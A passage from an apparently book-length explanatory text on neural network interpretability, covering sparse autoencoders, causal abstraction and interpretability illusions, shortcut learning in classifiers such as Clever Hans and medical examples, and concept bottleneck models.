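An SAE that finds meaningful features in a network with random weights has not found anything the network learned. The randomization test for heatmaps uses the same idea, and Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and copies with randomized weights. A language model described each feature from examples, and the researchers tested whether the description could be used to tell real activations from false ones.

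In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models. A control in which words had no consistent activations scored near chance. This may be because text is already a sparse mixture of words, and a random network largely preserves that structure. An SAE could then find a clear feature for a word even if the network had learned nothing about that word.

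But the features differed. In the random models, they tended to respond to one word or a few at every depth, while in the trained models they became less tied to particular words in later layers. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found considerably more structure in trained networks than in random ones. Their results undermine the average description score as proof that an SAE has found learned features, but don't show that the features of trained networks are illusory.

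Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but restricted what the SAE could learn. In one version, they fixed the feature directions at random values. In another, the directions could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) They tested these SAEs on a layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B.

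The SAEs with partly restricted directions did almost as well as fully trained ones. In one comparison, they accounted for 79% of the variance instead of 85%, and in another, their features had description scores of 0.88 instead of 0.90. But these SAEs could learn a great deal despite the restriction. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that starting point, while two random directions in a layer with 2,304 activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

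The SAEs with completely random directions are a better test. They accounted for only 58% of the variance, but did as well as trained SAEs at detecting a concept, such as the topic of a news article, from the single best feature. Both were right about 70% of the time. Among 73,728 features, some will match almost any concept by chance. A researcher who finds an SAE feature that tracks "sofa" therefore needs to show that no random direction tracks it equally well. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

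### Training the same autoencoder twice

If the features belong to the network, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the features recur when researchers change only the random seed, which sets the SAE's starting weights. Common features with clear meanings tend to recur, while rare ones vary a lot. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that an SAE's functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible features.

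Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, asked whether matching features also have the same effect. The experiments used DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into activations a classifier can use. Li trained five SAEs for each of three settings and paired each sampled feature with the feature in another SAE that best matched its direction. Li then removed each feature separately and compared the changes in the network's output, δ₁ and δ₂, over 500 images:

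error = Σ|δ₂ − δ₁|² / Σ|δ₁|²

A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, if the second change is in the same direction as the first but half the size, the error is exactly 0.25.

| Layer | Average features active per position | Pairs that passed | Features that passed with all four other SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 552 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 223 | 41% | 33% |
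| DINOv2, layer 11, with half as many features | 76 | 70% | 58% |

At worst, then, if someone removed a feature and reported the effect, removing its match in a second SAE would have about a one in eight chance of producing a similar effect. Similar directions did not guarantee similar effects. In layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 best-matched pairs failed, and features with similar directions can be active on different parts of an image. The second SAE usually had not just split the missing feature into several, since in the last setting a weighted mixture of all its features raised the number of passes only from 1,790 to 1,852 out of 2,560.

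The results also support SAEs to some extent. In the best setting, most features had effects that a second SAE reproduced, while no feature passed when Li paired it with one from an SAE with random directions. That control is weak, because a random direction is very unlikely to be close enough to a trained one. The share of features that passed was highest in the setting where the fewest were active at once. This suggests that a sparser SAE might be more reproducible, but the three settings also differ in other ways.

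Reproducible effects are good evidence that a feature is more than an accident of one training run, but weaker evidence that the network itself uses it as a single feature. In the two-unit example, every SAE might learn the combined feature for ears and a sofa because it gives a lower loss.

### What changing a feature can show

Defenders of SAEs can point out that changing the features often changes a network's behaviour in the expected way. One standard test takes a statement about Paris, replaces some of the SAE features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checks the model's answers. A successful edit changes the model's answer about the country to Japan but leaves its answer about the language as French. Korznikov and colleagues report results on a score that combines these two requirements and has a maximum of 1. Trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 and SAEs with random directions scored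 0.57 to 0.62, so learning the directions helps.

But the SAEs with partly restricted directions reached 0.78, higher than the fully trained ones. The test also trains a selector to choose which features to swap, so some of the success comes from the selector. A successful edit shows that the chosen features together can control a fact, but each may not be a separate part of the network's own computation, since very different sets of features can produce similar edits.

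Barez and colleagues recommend three more specific checks. For a "sofa" feature in the cat and dog classifier, these would test whether removing the feature eliminates the effect of sofas on the label, whether activating it alone produces that effect, and whether changing it leaves the effects of other concepts unchanged. A feature that passed all three would be much better evidence that the network relies on sofas than a unit that responds most strongly to pictures containing them.

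Better training may also produce better features. TopK succeeded on artificial data, and CODEC was better at finding units that matter to a class when its autoencoder used contributions instead of activations. Barez and colleagues describe work that retrains a language model together with its SAE and pushes the feature directions towards being perpendicular. Each set of activations then has only one description, which removes the ambiguity in the two-unit example, but these descriptions apply to the retrained model and may not fit the original.

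Other researchers use cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but reconstruct the output of each block of neurons from features in the same and earlier layers. When they replaced the output of every block in an 18-layer language model with its reconstruction, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The reconstructions therefore omitted or distorted much of what the model computes.

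### When a plain probe is enough

Some of the evidence against SAEs comes from practical tasks, where they can be compared with simpler methods. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies in which SAEs generalised poorly to new tasks or did worse than expected in applications. Absorption is one reason to expect a probe to be better at detecting a known concept. A probe trained to detect words starting with S has "short" among its examples, so training pushes it to classify that word correctly, whereas an SAE's loss doesn't require the "starts with S" feature to respond to "short". Researchers use probes to find absorption by looking for inputs on which the probe responds strongly and the SAE feature doesn't.

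Barez and colleagues therefore say that probes and other methods trained on labels may be more reliable when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. An SAE would be more useful for finding a feature nobody had thought to label, such as one in SmartCredit's activations that represents an applicant's taste for French film. Lucie's bank could then test that feature by changing it and recomputing her score.

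## Several explanations that fit the same network

Suppose Lucie's bank changes the feature for French film and her score moves as predicted. The bank's explanation of SmartCredit has passed a causal test, but a rival explanation might pass the same test. How often that happens depends on what counts as passing, so researchers have tried to define passing exactly.

### Causal abstraction

The most developed definition is causal abstraction, which compares a network with a simple algorithm that has named variables. A researcher decides which activations stand for which variable. The algorithm explains the network if changing a variable always gives the same answer as making the matching change to the activations. In practice, researchers usually patch in values from another input. They report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patches after which the network and the algorithm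 agree.

Two different algorithms can both score 100%. Take a network that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs a and b is 1. It has two hidden layers of two units:

x = max(0, 2a + b − 1) and y = max(0, b − a)

r = max(0, x + y) and s = max(0, x − y − 1)

score = r − 2s

The answer is 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise.

| a, b | x, y | r, s | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
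| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm, "either alone", checks whether only a is 1 and whether only b is 1, and outputs 1 if either is true. Another, "not both", checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false.

"Either alone" fits the first hidden layer. We read "a alone" as true when x is 1 (and false when x is 0 or 2), and "b alone" as true when y is 1. If we run the network on a = 0, b = 1 and patch in x from the input a = 1, b = 1, then x is 2 and y is 1, so r is 3, s is 0 and the answer is 1. The algorithm also gives 1, because "b alone" is still true.

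"Not both" fits the second hidden layer, where a positive r means "at least one" and s = 1 means "both". Patching s between the same two inputs gives a score of 1 − 2 = −1 and an answer of 0, as the algorithm predicts. Every other patch within either layer also matches the algorithm's predictions.

A researcher can reconcile the two algorithms by looking at both layers, because the network effectively turns one description into the other. But a researcher who tested only one algorithm would get a perfect score and see no hint of the other.

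Patching does rule out some rival explanations. An algorithm that outputs 1 whenever "at least one" and "both" have different truth values is right on all four inputs. But if we patch r from (0, 0) into (1, 1), "at least one" becomes false while "both" stays true, so the algorithm outputs 1 and the network outputs 0.

### Counting the explanations

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each.

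They first ran every possible circuit as if it were a separate network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they looked for ways to read its units as logic gates whose values were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from algorithms, listing 56 formulas for XOR, choosing two, and searching for groups of units that matched the formulas' variables under patching. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with some for each formula.

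These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by only one connection, and so do two mappings that place the same algorithm in different units. The 45,500 readings also passed a weaker test that didn't involve patching between inputs. The 159 mappings are more worrying, because they passed the stricter test and came from only two of the 56 formulas.

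The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks they trained had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. This gives some hope that large models, which do many things at once, have fewer explanations, but nobody can search one exhaustively to check.

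### Mappings that can fit anything

In the XOR network, each variable corresponded to one unit. If a concept is spread over many units, researchers first have to transform the activations so that each variable corresponds to a separate part of the result. Distributed alignment search, a common method, trains this transformation so that patches produce the answers the algorithm predicts. The transformation is usually linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

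Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs the task, given some assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
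- The network has enough units, suitably ordered, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network gets the task right.

Roughly, if different inputs produce different activations, the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough transformation can work out what the algorithm would do and supply activations that produce that answer. The transformation then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. This assumption fails in the XOR network's second layer, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) both give r = 1 and s = 0. No transformation of that layer can recover which input was on, so "either alone" can't fit there. Sutter and colleagues argue that the assumption is realistic for language models, and prove that it almost certainly holds for transformers before training, ignoring rounding.

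Their experiments went further than the theorem. They tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm first determines the order of the names and then picks one. With a non-linear transformation, the algorithm reached 100% accuracy even on models with random weights, which can't do the task.

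But the transformation failed on test sentences with names absent from its training, so it had learned something about particular names rather than a general procedure. The theorem guarantees that a perfect transformation exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

### A direction that wakes a dormant pathway

Even linear transformations can mislead, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed with a network of three hidden units that copies a number t from input to output:

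u1 = t, u2 = 0, u3 = t

output = 0·u1 + 2·u2 + 1·u3

The copying goes through u3. The unit u1 tracks the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit u2 could affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 for every input. We now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| What is patched | u1, u2, u3 afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| u3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
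| u1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| u2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| the direction u1 + u2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

Patching the direction u1 + u2 raises the sum of the two activations from 1 to 5 and leaves their difference at 1, so u1 becomes 3 and u2 becomes 2. The output changes exactly as if we had patched u3. The direction tracks the input through u1 and affects the output through u2, although neither unit carries information from the input to the output in normal use. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

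They looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about the mango. They used distributed alignment search to find a direction in one layer's units that seemed to encode which name came first. They then measured how much patching reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where a 100% reduction would remove the preference. Patching along the direction reduced the preference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that was disconnected from the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the main stream of activations between layers reduced the preference by 140.7% before the same removal and 127.5% after it.

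In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". Because the 46.7% reduction changed only 4.2% of the model's answers, they interpret the result as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often share a signal, so three such effects together could reliably change the answer.

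Wu and colleagues also applied the removal test to u3, the unit that carries the input. Patching what remained of its direction gave an output of only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would wrongly class u3 as illusory. This result depends on leaving the remaining direction shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, gives an output of 5, but doing the same for the illusory direction also gives 5, so neither version of the test distinguishes the two in this network.

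A deeper objection is that the small network has no privileged units. Wu and colleagues describe it as copying its input in two different ways, like the formula t − t + t. Makelov and colleagues accept that rotating the hidden layer would swap the roles of the genuine and illusory directions, but argue that doing the same in GPT-2 would require mixing activations from separate components. They seem right about GPT-2, because a layer that as a whole slightly counteracts the change probably isn't where the model normally stores the order of the names.

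Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) turn this comparison into a general check in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that if one splits a layer's activations into perpendicular directions, the effects of patching each direction add up approximately to the effect of patching them all. In the copying network, u3 has an effect of 4, u1 + u2 has an effect of 4, and u1 − u2 has an effect of −4. The total is 4, the change from 1 to 5. A direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole layer only if the rest of the layer has an opposite effect.

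Training often selects such directions. The usual training method rewards ever larger effects, and in one language model it produced a direction that moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across 14 models, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. Patching the whole layer is a simple safeguard because it requires no training.

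### Simplicity and other virtues

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose using this and other explanatory virtues to assess accounts of networks. An explanation should unify many observations, predict new ones and be hard to vary, which means that small edits can't improve its balance of accuracy and complexity:

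log P(data | explanation) − complexity

An account of SmartCredit that adds a special rule for each awkward applicant would gain accuracy, but lose more in complexity.

Simplicity has several measures, and they can disagree. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of things an explanation posits, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that generates it. In the XOR example, both explanations need three two-input gates, but "either alone" also needs two NOTs, while "not both" needs one. "Not both" is simpler if NOT counts as a gate, and otherwise they tie. Either way, the count is no reason to doubt what the patches suggest about how the network's first layer works.

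Méloux and colleagues likewise found that simplicity couldn't single out one explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a case where two equally minimal explanations are mirror images, so no preference that treats the two sides alike could choose between them. Testing whether an explanation predicts new behaviour is a better way to choose. Gao and colleagues, for example, predicted that long lists would confuse their bracket circuit. This requires more experiments, and it can't separate explanations that make the same predictions.

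### Restricting the mappings

Allowing only linear transformations avoids the worst consequence of Sutter and colleagues' theorem. In their largest Pythia model, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after training, and their scores broadly followed the model's accuracy. But the mappings sometimes scored higher than the model, so even linear mappings may have learned part of the task.

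The restriction also assumes that networks store information linearly, which is an open question. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model, though researchers had found non-linear representations in small networks trained to repeat sequences. If large models have such variables, a linear search would miss them. Even with the restriction, more than one explanation can fit the same network. Both algorithms in the XOR example use single units, the strictest kind of mapping, and Méloux and colleagues' 159 mappings also used groups of individual units.

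### Comparing networks without explaining them

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to determine whether two networks work the same way without describing how they work. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter to the task. They then check whether a network's activations resemble its own variant's more closely than the other network's, allowing for linear transformations. If the networks work the same way, the network's own variant should be the closer match about half the time, and the score is close to 1. If its own variant is always the closer match, the score is 0.

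One test used networks built to detect whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Networks that used four different sorting methods had an average score of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with networks that counted duplicates. On a task of choosing between two names, the average score between GPT-2 and Pythia models was 0.13, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. Earlier studies found that the families use different circuits.

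If a small model matches a large one, researchers could study the small one instead, but they would still have to explain at least one of them. The method also requires knowing which parts don't matter. To identify those parts, Sun and Toneva relied on circuits that others had already found, so any mistakes in those circuits could affect their results. Lucie's bank could use a high score as evidence that a new version of SmartCredit works like the old one, but the score wouldn't explain why either version refused her.

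### Accepting more than one

Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that different explanations of the same network could coexist similarly if each is useful for prediction or control. An engineer who wants to edit a model may not care whether the model normally uses a particular direction, as long as the edit works on new inputs without side effects.

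*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer and report every explanation that answers them equally well. The paper adds that asking fewer questions can't make an explanation unique, because it can only increase the number of explanations that fit. Asking more can help, especially through new interventions.

Accepting several explanations is least satisfactory when someone wants to know why a particular decision was made. Suppose one account of SmartCredit attributes Lucie's score to her income, another attributes it to her taste in film, and both have passed every test so far. If the bank could choose freely between them, it would presumably cite her income. It should instead look for a patch for which the two accounts predict different results, and run it on her data.

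## Right labels for the wrong reasons

If Lucie's bank learns which account of SmartCredit is true, it may also learn that her score was based on poor evidence, even if the score was about right. Studying how often accurate classifiers have this problem is easier if we start with a task whose correct reasons we already know.

### A welfare rule with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies by meeting all six of these conditions:

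1. The person is at least 60 if a woman, or 65 if a man.
2. The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The person is married to the patient.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person has no more than £3,000 in capital.
6. The person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, and at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

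A program generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. Each case listed 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant ones. Networks with one, two and three hidden layers then classified 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75% of new cases correctly.

To test whether the networks had learned the age condition, Bench-Capon created people who met the other five conditions and varied their age from 0 to 100. The networks with one and two hidden layers accepted these people at every age. The third network responded to age, but it accepted people who were far too young, and its age thresholds for men and women differed by 15 years instead of 5. It was also the least accurate of the three. The distance condition had almost no effect in any of the networks.

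The networks could do this well because most ineligible people in the data failed several conditions at once. Suppose a network checks four conditions perfectly and assumes that everyone meets the other two, age and distance. Of every 1,200 ineligible cases, the program generated 800 to fail one of the four, so the network gets those right. The other 400 fail on age or distance, but their remaining facts are random, so each of the four conditions rules out about half of the cases that remain. About 400 × (1/2)⁴ = 25 cases meet all four, and the network wrongly labels them eligible. That is 25 mistakes in 2,400 cases, or an accuracy of about 99%.

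Accuracy fell to between 72% and 77% on test cases where each ineligible case failed exactly one condition. If half of the test cases were eligible, a network that checked four conditions perfectly would have scored 83%, so the networks had probably not fully learned the other four conditions either.

Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on cases that failed only one condition. The network with one hidden layer again scored 99.25% on the original test, but its accuracy on cases with a single failure rose from 72% to 98%. It still accepted women from age 45 and men from age 50. Two networks with the same accuracy on the original test had learned very different rules. Bench-Capon could identify the bad rule only because he knew the right one, since nothing in the weights indicated that a person's sex mattered more than some of the irrelevant facts.

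### Testing one condition at a time

In *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (2021), Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and more data. The table gives their results for networks with one hidden layer. In the last two columns, a single condition determines who is eligible.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Age and sex | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400, ineligible for any number of reasons | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
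| 50,000, ineligible for any number of reasons | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000, ineligible for exactly one reason | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

Answering "eligible" every time would score 42.5% on the age test and 50% on the distance test. Using about twenty times as much data improved the networks only a little, while choosing the data better nearly solved the problem.

Steging and colleagues turned this into a general method. They check that a system's accuracy on an ordinary test is high, ask experts to help design test sets that each isolate one condition, and measure the system's accuracy on those sets. They applied the method to the Dutch law on when someone must repair damage, which they reduced to ten yes-or-no facts. Networks trained on 500 cases scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. On cases that depended only on whether the act was imputable to the person, they scored 91% to 94%,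 only a little better than the 87.5% they would have scored by always answering "yes".

Language models can have similar gaps. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested leading models on eligibility rules and found that they were highly accurate on simple rules but failed systematically when exceptions were nested three deep. The failure rate has been falling as developers update the models.

Measuring which facts influence the output cannot replace these tests. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging and colleagues applied SHAP and a similar method, LIME, to the welfare networks. With 2,400 training cases, SHAP left sex and patient type out of its top 20 facts, which correctly suggested a problem. With 50,000 cases, it ranked distance and patient type highly. Both facts influenced the output, but not in the way the rule requires, and the network correctly classified only 64% of the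 cases that depended on them.

### The horse and the source tag

Photographs don't come with a written rule for labelling them, so researchers have to notice a suspicious reason before they can test it. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of program that summarises small patches of a picture statistically and computes a weighted sum of the results. They recognised horses about equally well. The network scored 81.6% and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5% on average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks horse pictures above others.

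The neural network's heatmaps marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's often marked the lower left corner, where some pictures had a tag naming their source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such tags, and researchers had used the collection for almost a decade without noticing them.

Lapuschkin and colleagues then removed the tag from a horse picture. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". Ordinary testing had not exposed the classifier's reliance on the tag because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags.

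Lapuschkin and colleagues found that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by eye, and found it by using a program to group similar heatmaps.

The edited pictures are much better evidence than the heatmaps. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three sets of pictures. One set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, another had it on half of each, and the third had none. They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a random picture of one class gets a higher score for that class than a random picture of the other. The networks trained on the first set had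 clearly learned to use the watermark, since they scored 0.92 on similar pictures but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

Five heatmap methods rated the watermark about twice as important as an average part of the picture, regardless of which pictures the network was trained on. Whether the watermark was informative or evenly spread in the training pictures explained at most 3% of the variation in its importance. The heatmaps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained on pictures without watermarks.

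Some of those heatmaps may still have been accurate about causes. Networks trained on images without watermarks did worse when watermarks appeared, so the watermarks did affect their output. But someone looking for bad reasons needs to distinguish a watermark that counted as evidence for "dog" from one that merely disturbed the network. Clark and colleagues couldn't do this because they ignored the sign of each pixel's importance.

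### Shortcuts in medicine

A shortcut, or Clever Hans effect, is a bad reason that usually gives the right answer. The second name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. A shortcut in a pretrained network can affect every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network pretrained on a large collection of X-rays. They combined 2,597 X-rays from one source, all of people without COVID, with 535 from another, some showing COVID and some not.

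The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It was right about every X-ray from the first source, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID in 40% of the uninfected people from the second. Kauffmann and colleagues found that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID X-rays as similar because of text printed on the images.

Heatmaps tend to highlight sharp edges anyway, and text has many, so this analysis needs support from other tests. Kauffmann and colleagues provide such support for CLIP, a general network trained to match pictures with text. A classifier based on CLIP identified types of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when they inserted a logo into every picture. They suggest that CLIP and PubMedCLIP respond strongly to writing because it helps to match a picture with its text. If so, collecting more pictures of the same kind might not remove the shortcut.

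Some shortcuts rely on real biology. *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) examines networks that predict a tumour's molecular properties from pictures of its tissue. According to Clinical Lab Products, the study covered more than 8,000 patient samples from four types of cancer. ICT&Health's *AI cancer prediction models may rely on visual shortcuts* gives the example of mutations in the gene BRAF, which often occur with microsatellite instability. A network can predict the mutation by detecting the instability.

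The instability is evidence about the tumour, unlike a photographer's tag, but it doesn't help distinguish two patients who both have it when only one has the mutation. Dawood and colleagues found that accuracy varied substantially with such related properties. Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to how far a doctor should trust the prediction for a particular patient.

Other shortcuts have nothing to do with the patient. *All I Hear is Noise* (2026) cites a study that detected Alzheimer's disease with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings. The length of a pause might be a symptom, but such high accuracy without any speech suggests that the recordings of patients and healthy people differed in some other way, such as background noise.

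Sometimes accuracy is no evidence of good reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), the language model GPT 5.4 predicted the outcomes of human rights cases with 77% to 82% accuracy, depending on the set-up. The court had found a violation in 77% of these cases, so always answering "violation" would have matched two of the three set-ups and got only one fewer case right than the third. The model carried out most of the relevant steps of legal reasoning, but its accuracy doesn't show that those steps helped.

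### Regularities without a name

A reason that looks strange to people may still be a good one. In *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, Boge (2024) imagines a network trained on a vast, poorly understood dataset. It learns to predict from features that hold up well on new data, but humans have no concept for these features and can't easily recognise them. Boge calls this the Actually Smart Hans Problem, because prediction has outpaced human understanding.

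Such a network may contain what Boge calls a functional concept proxy, which plays part of the role that a concept plays in human reasoning but fails in situations where a real concept would not. Boge doesn't assume that the network has concepts. The proxy might track a useful regularity or a shortcut.

AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows why scientists might face this problem. In a 2020 competition, about two thirds of its predictions were as accurate as experimental measurements. Boge quotes a staff member of Foldit, a protein-folding game, who said that AlphaFold had improved prediction without directly increasing our understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. People may also struggle to extract familiar features from a large network, so this lack of understanding doesn't prove that AlphaFold2 uses features we have no concept for.

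Looking for familiar concepts inside a network could make the problem worse. *Determining breast cancer biomarker status and associated morphological features using deep learning* found that its models had mostly learned associations that pathologists already knew. But it warns that people tend to see and describe only what they know. An unfamiliar feature could therefore go unreported.

Steging and colleagues' method can't distinguish an unfamiliar regularity from a shortcut, because experts can't design a test for a condition they don't know about. They can still check whether the network works on data from other hospitals, with other equipment, and within groups of similar patients. A network that relies on a source tag would probably fail these checks. Passing them repeatedly would be evidence of a real regularity, but a network could also pass by using a shortcut present in every hospital's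 data.

### Concept bottleneck models

Another approach is to build a network that has to use named concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues proposed a general design for this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The network has two parts:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first part, g, turns a picture x into a short list of activations ĉ, one for each concept, such as "pointed ears" or "whiskers". The second part, f, computes the label from this list alone. Training requires pictures labelled with both their concepts and their class. A user can inspect the concepts behind a label, correct one that is wrong, and see whether the label changes.

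One can train the two parts separately, giving f the true concepts, or train them together by minimising

loss = label error + λ · concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. In a test with 200 species of bird and 112 concepts, Koh and colleagues reported an accuracy of about 82% for an ordinary network, 80% for a bottleneck trained together and 76% for one trained separately.

Part of the advantage of training the parts together may come from leakage, which is extra information that passes through the concept units. Suppose the unit for pointed ears produces these activations:

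| Picture | "Pointed ears" unit | Label if the threshold is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat with pointed ears, on a sofa | 0.9 | cat |
| Dog with pointed ears, on grass | 0.7 | dog |
| Dog with floppy ears, on grass | 0.1 | dog |

If we count any activation above 0.5 as "yes", the unit is right about the ears in every picture. But f can use a threshold of 0.8 and still get every label right. The sofa then separates the first two animals, because it raises the activation from 0.7 to 0.9. In the bank example, the equivalent would be a unit named "low income" whose exact value also depended on an applicant's taste in film.

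Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They used only two concepts, whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, and tried to predict whether other digits were odd or even. Both concepts are false for all of those other digits, so they contain no information about the label. Yet the network did better than chance by using the exact activations of the concept units.

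The simplest remedy is to round each concept to 0 or 1 before it reaches f. In the table, the first two pictures then both get a 1, and the network can no longer distinguish that cat from that dog. Rounding lowers accuracy whenever the named concepts are not enough to determine the label. It also discards legitimate uncertainty, such as an activation of 0.6 for partly hidden ears.

In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez tried to recover some of the lost accuracy. They kept the concepts as yes-or-no values but let the prediction of each concept depend on the others, since concepts such as wing colour and tail colour often go together. They also added a side channel, a few unnamed units that carry information the concepts leave out. The side channel keeps that information out of the concept units, but the label no longer depends only on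 named concepts.

It is also hard to interpret a loss of accuracy after closing a leak. The leak might have carried a shortcut, in which case the network is better without it, or a real regularity that nobody has named. Testing on new pictures from other sources would help distinguish the two. The concept units need the same testing, because even with rounding, a unit named "pointed ears" could respond mainly to sofas, and this mistake would affect every label that depends on the unit.

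## A formal proposal for treating activations as reasons

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (Hornischer and Leitgeb, 2025) interprets the units of an ordinary network after training, whereas a concept bottleneck fixes what some units should mean before training starts. The paper treats every unit as a reason for or against propositions such as "this picture shows a cat", and gives a formula for the strength of each reason. This bears directly on the last of our four claims, that an activation is a reason for the label.

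The formula comes from a theory of how reasons should change beliefs. In *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, Leitgeb takes a reason to be a fact that supports a belief with some numerical strength. Dark clouds are a reason to expect rain, and a weather forecast may be another. The strengths of reasons add up, and opposing reasons can cancel out. Leitgeb's axioms imply that a reason behaves like a vector (a list of numbers) and changes probabilities in one particular way.

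### From activations to strengths

To apply the theory to a unit, one takes these steps:

1. Choose a finite set of cases, such as labelled pictures, and give each a starting probability. A proposition is the set of cases in which it is true, so "cat" is the set of cat pictures.
2. Record the unit's activation on every case. This list is the unit's reasons vector, x.
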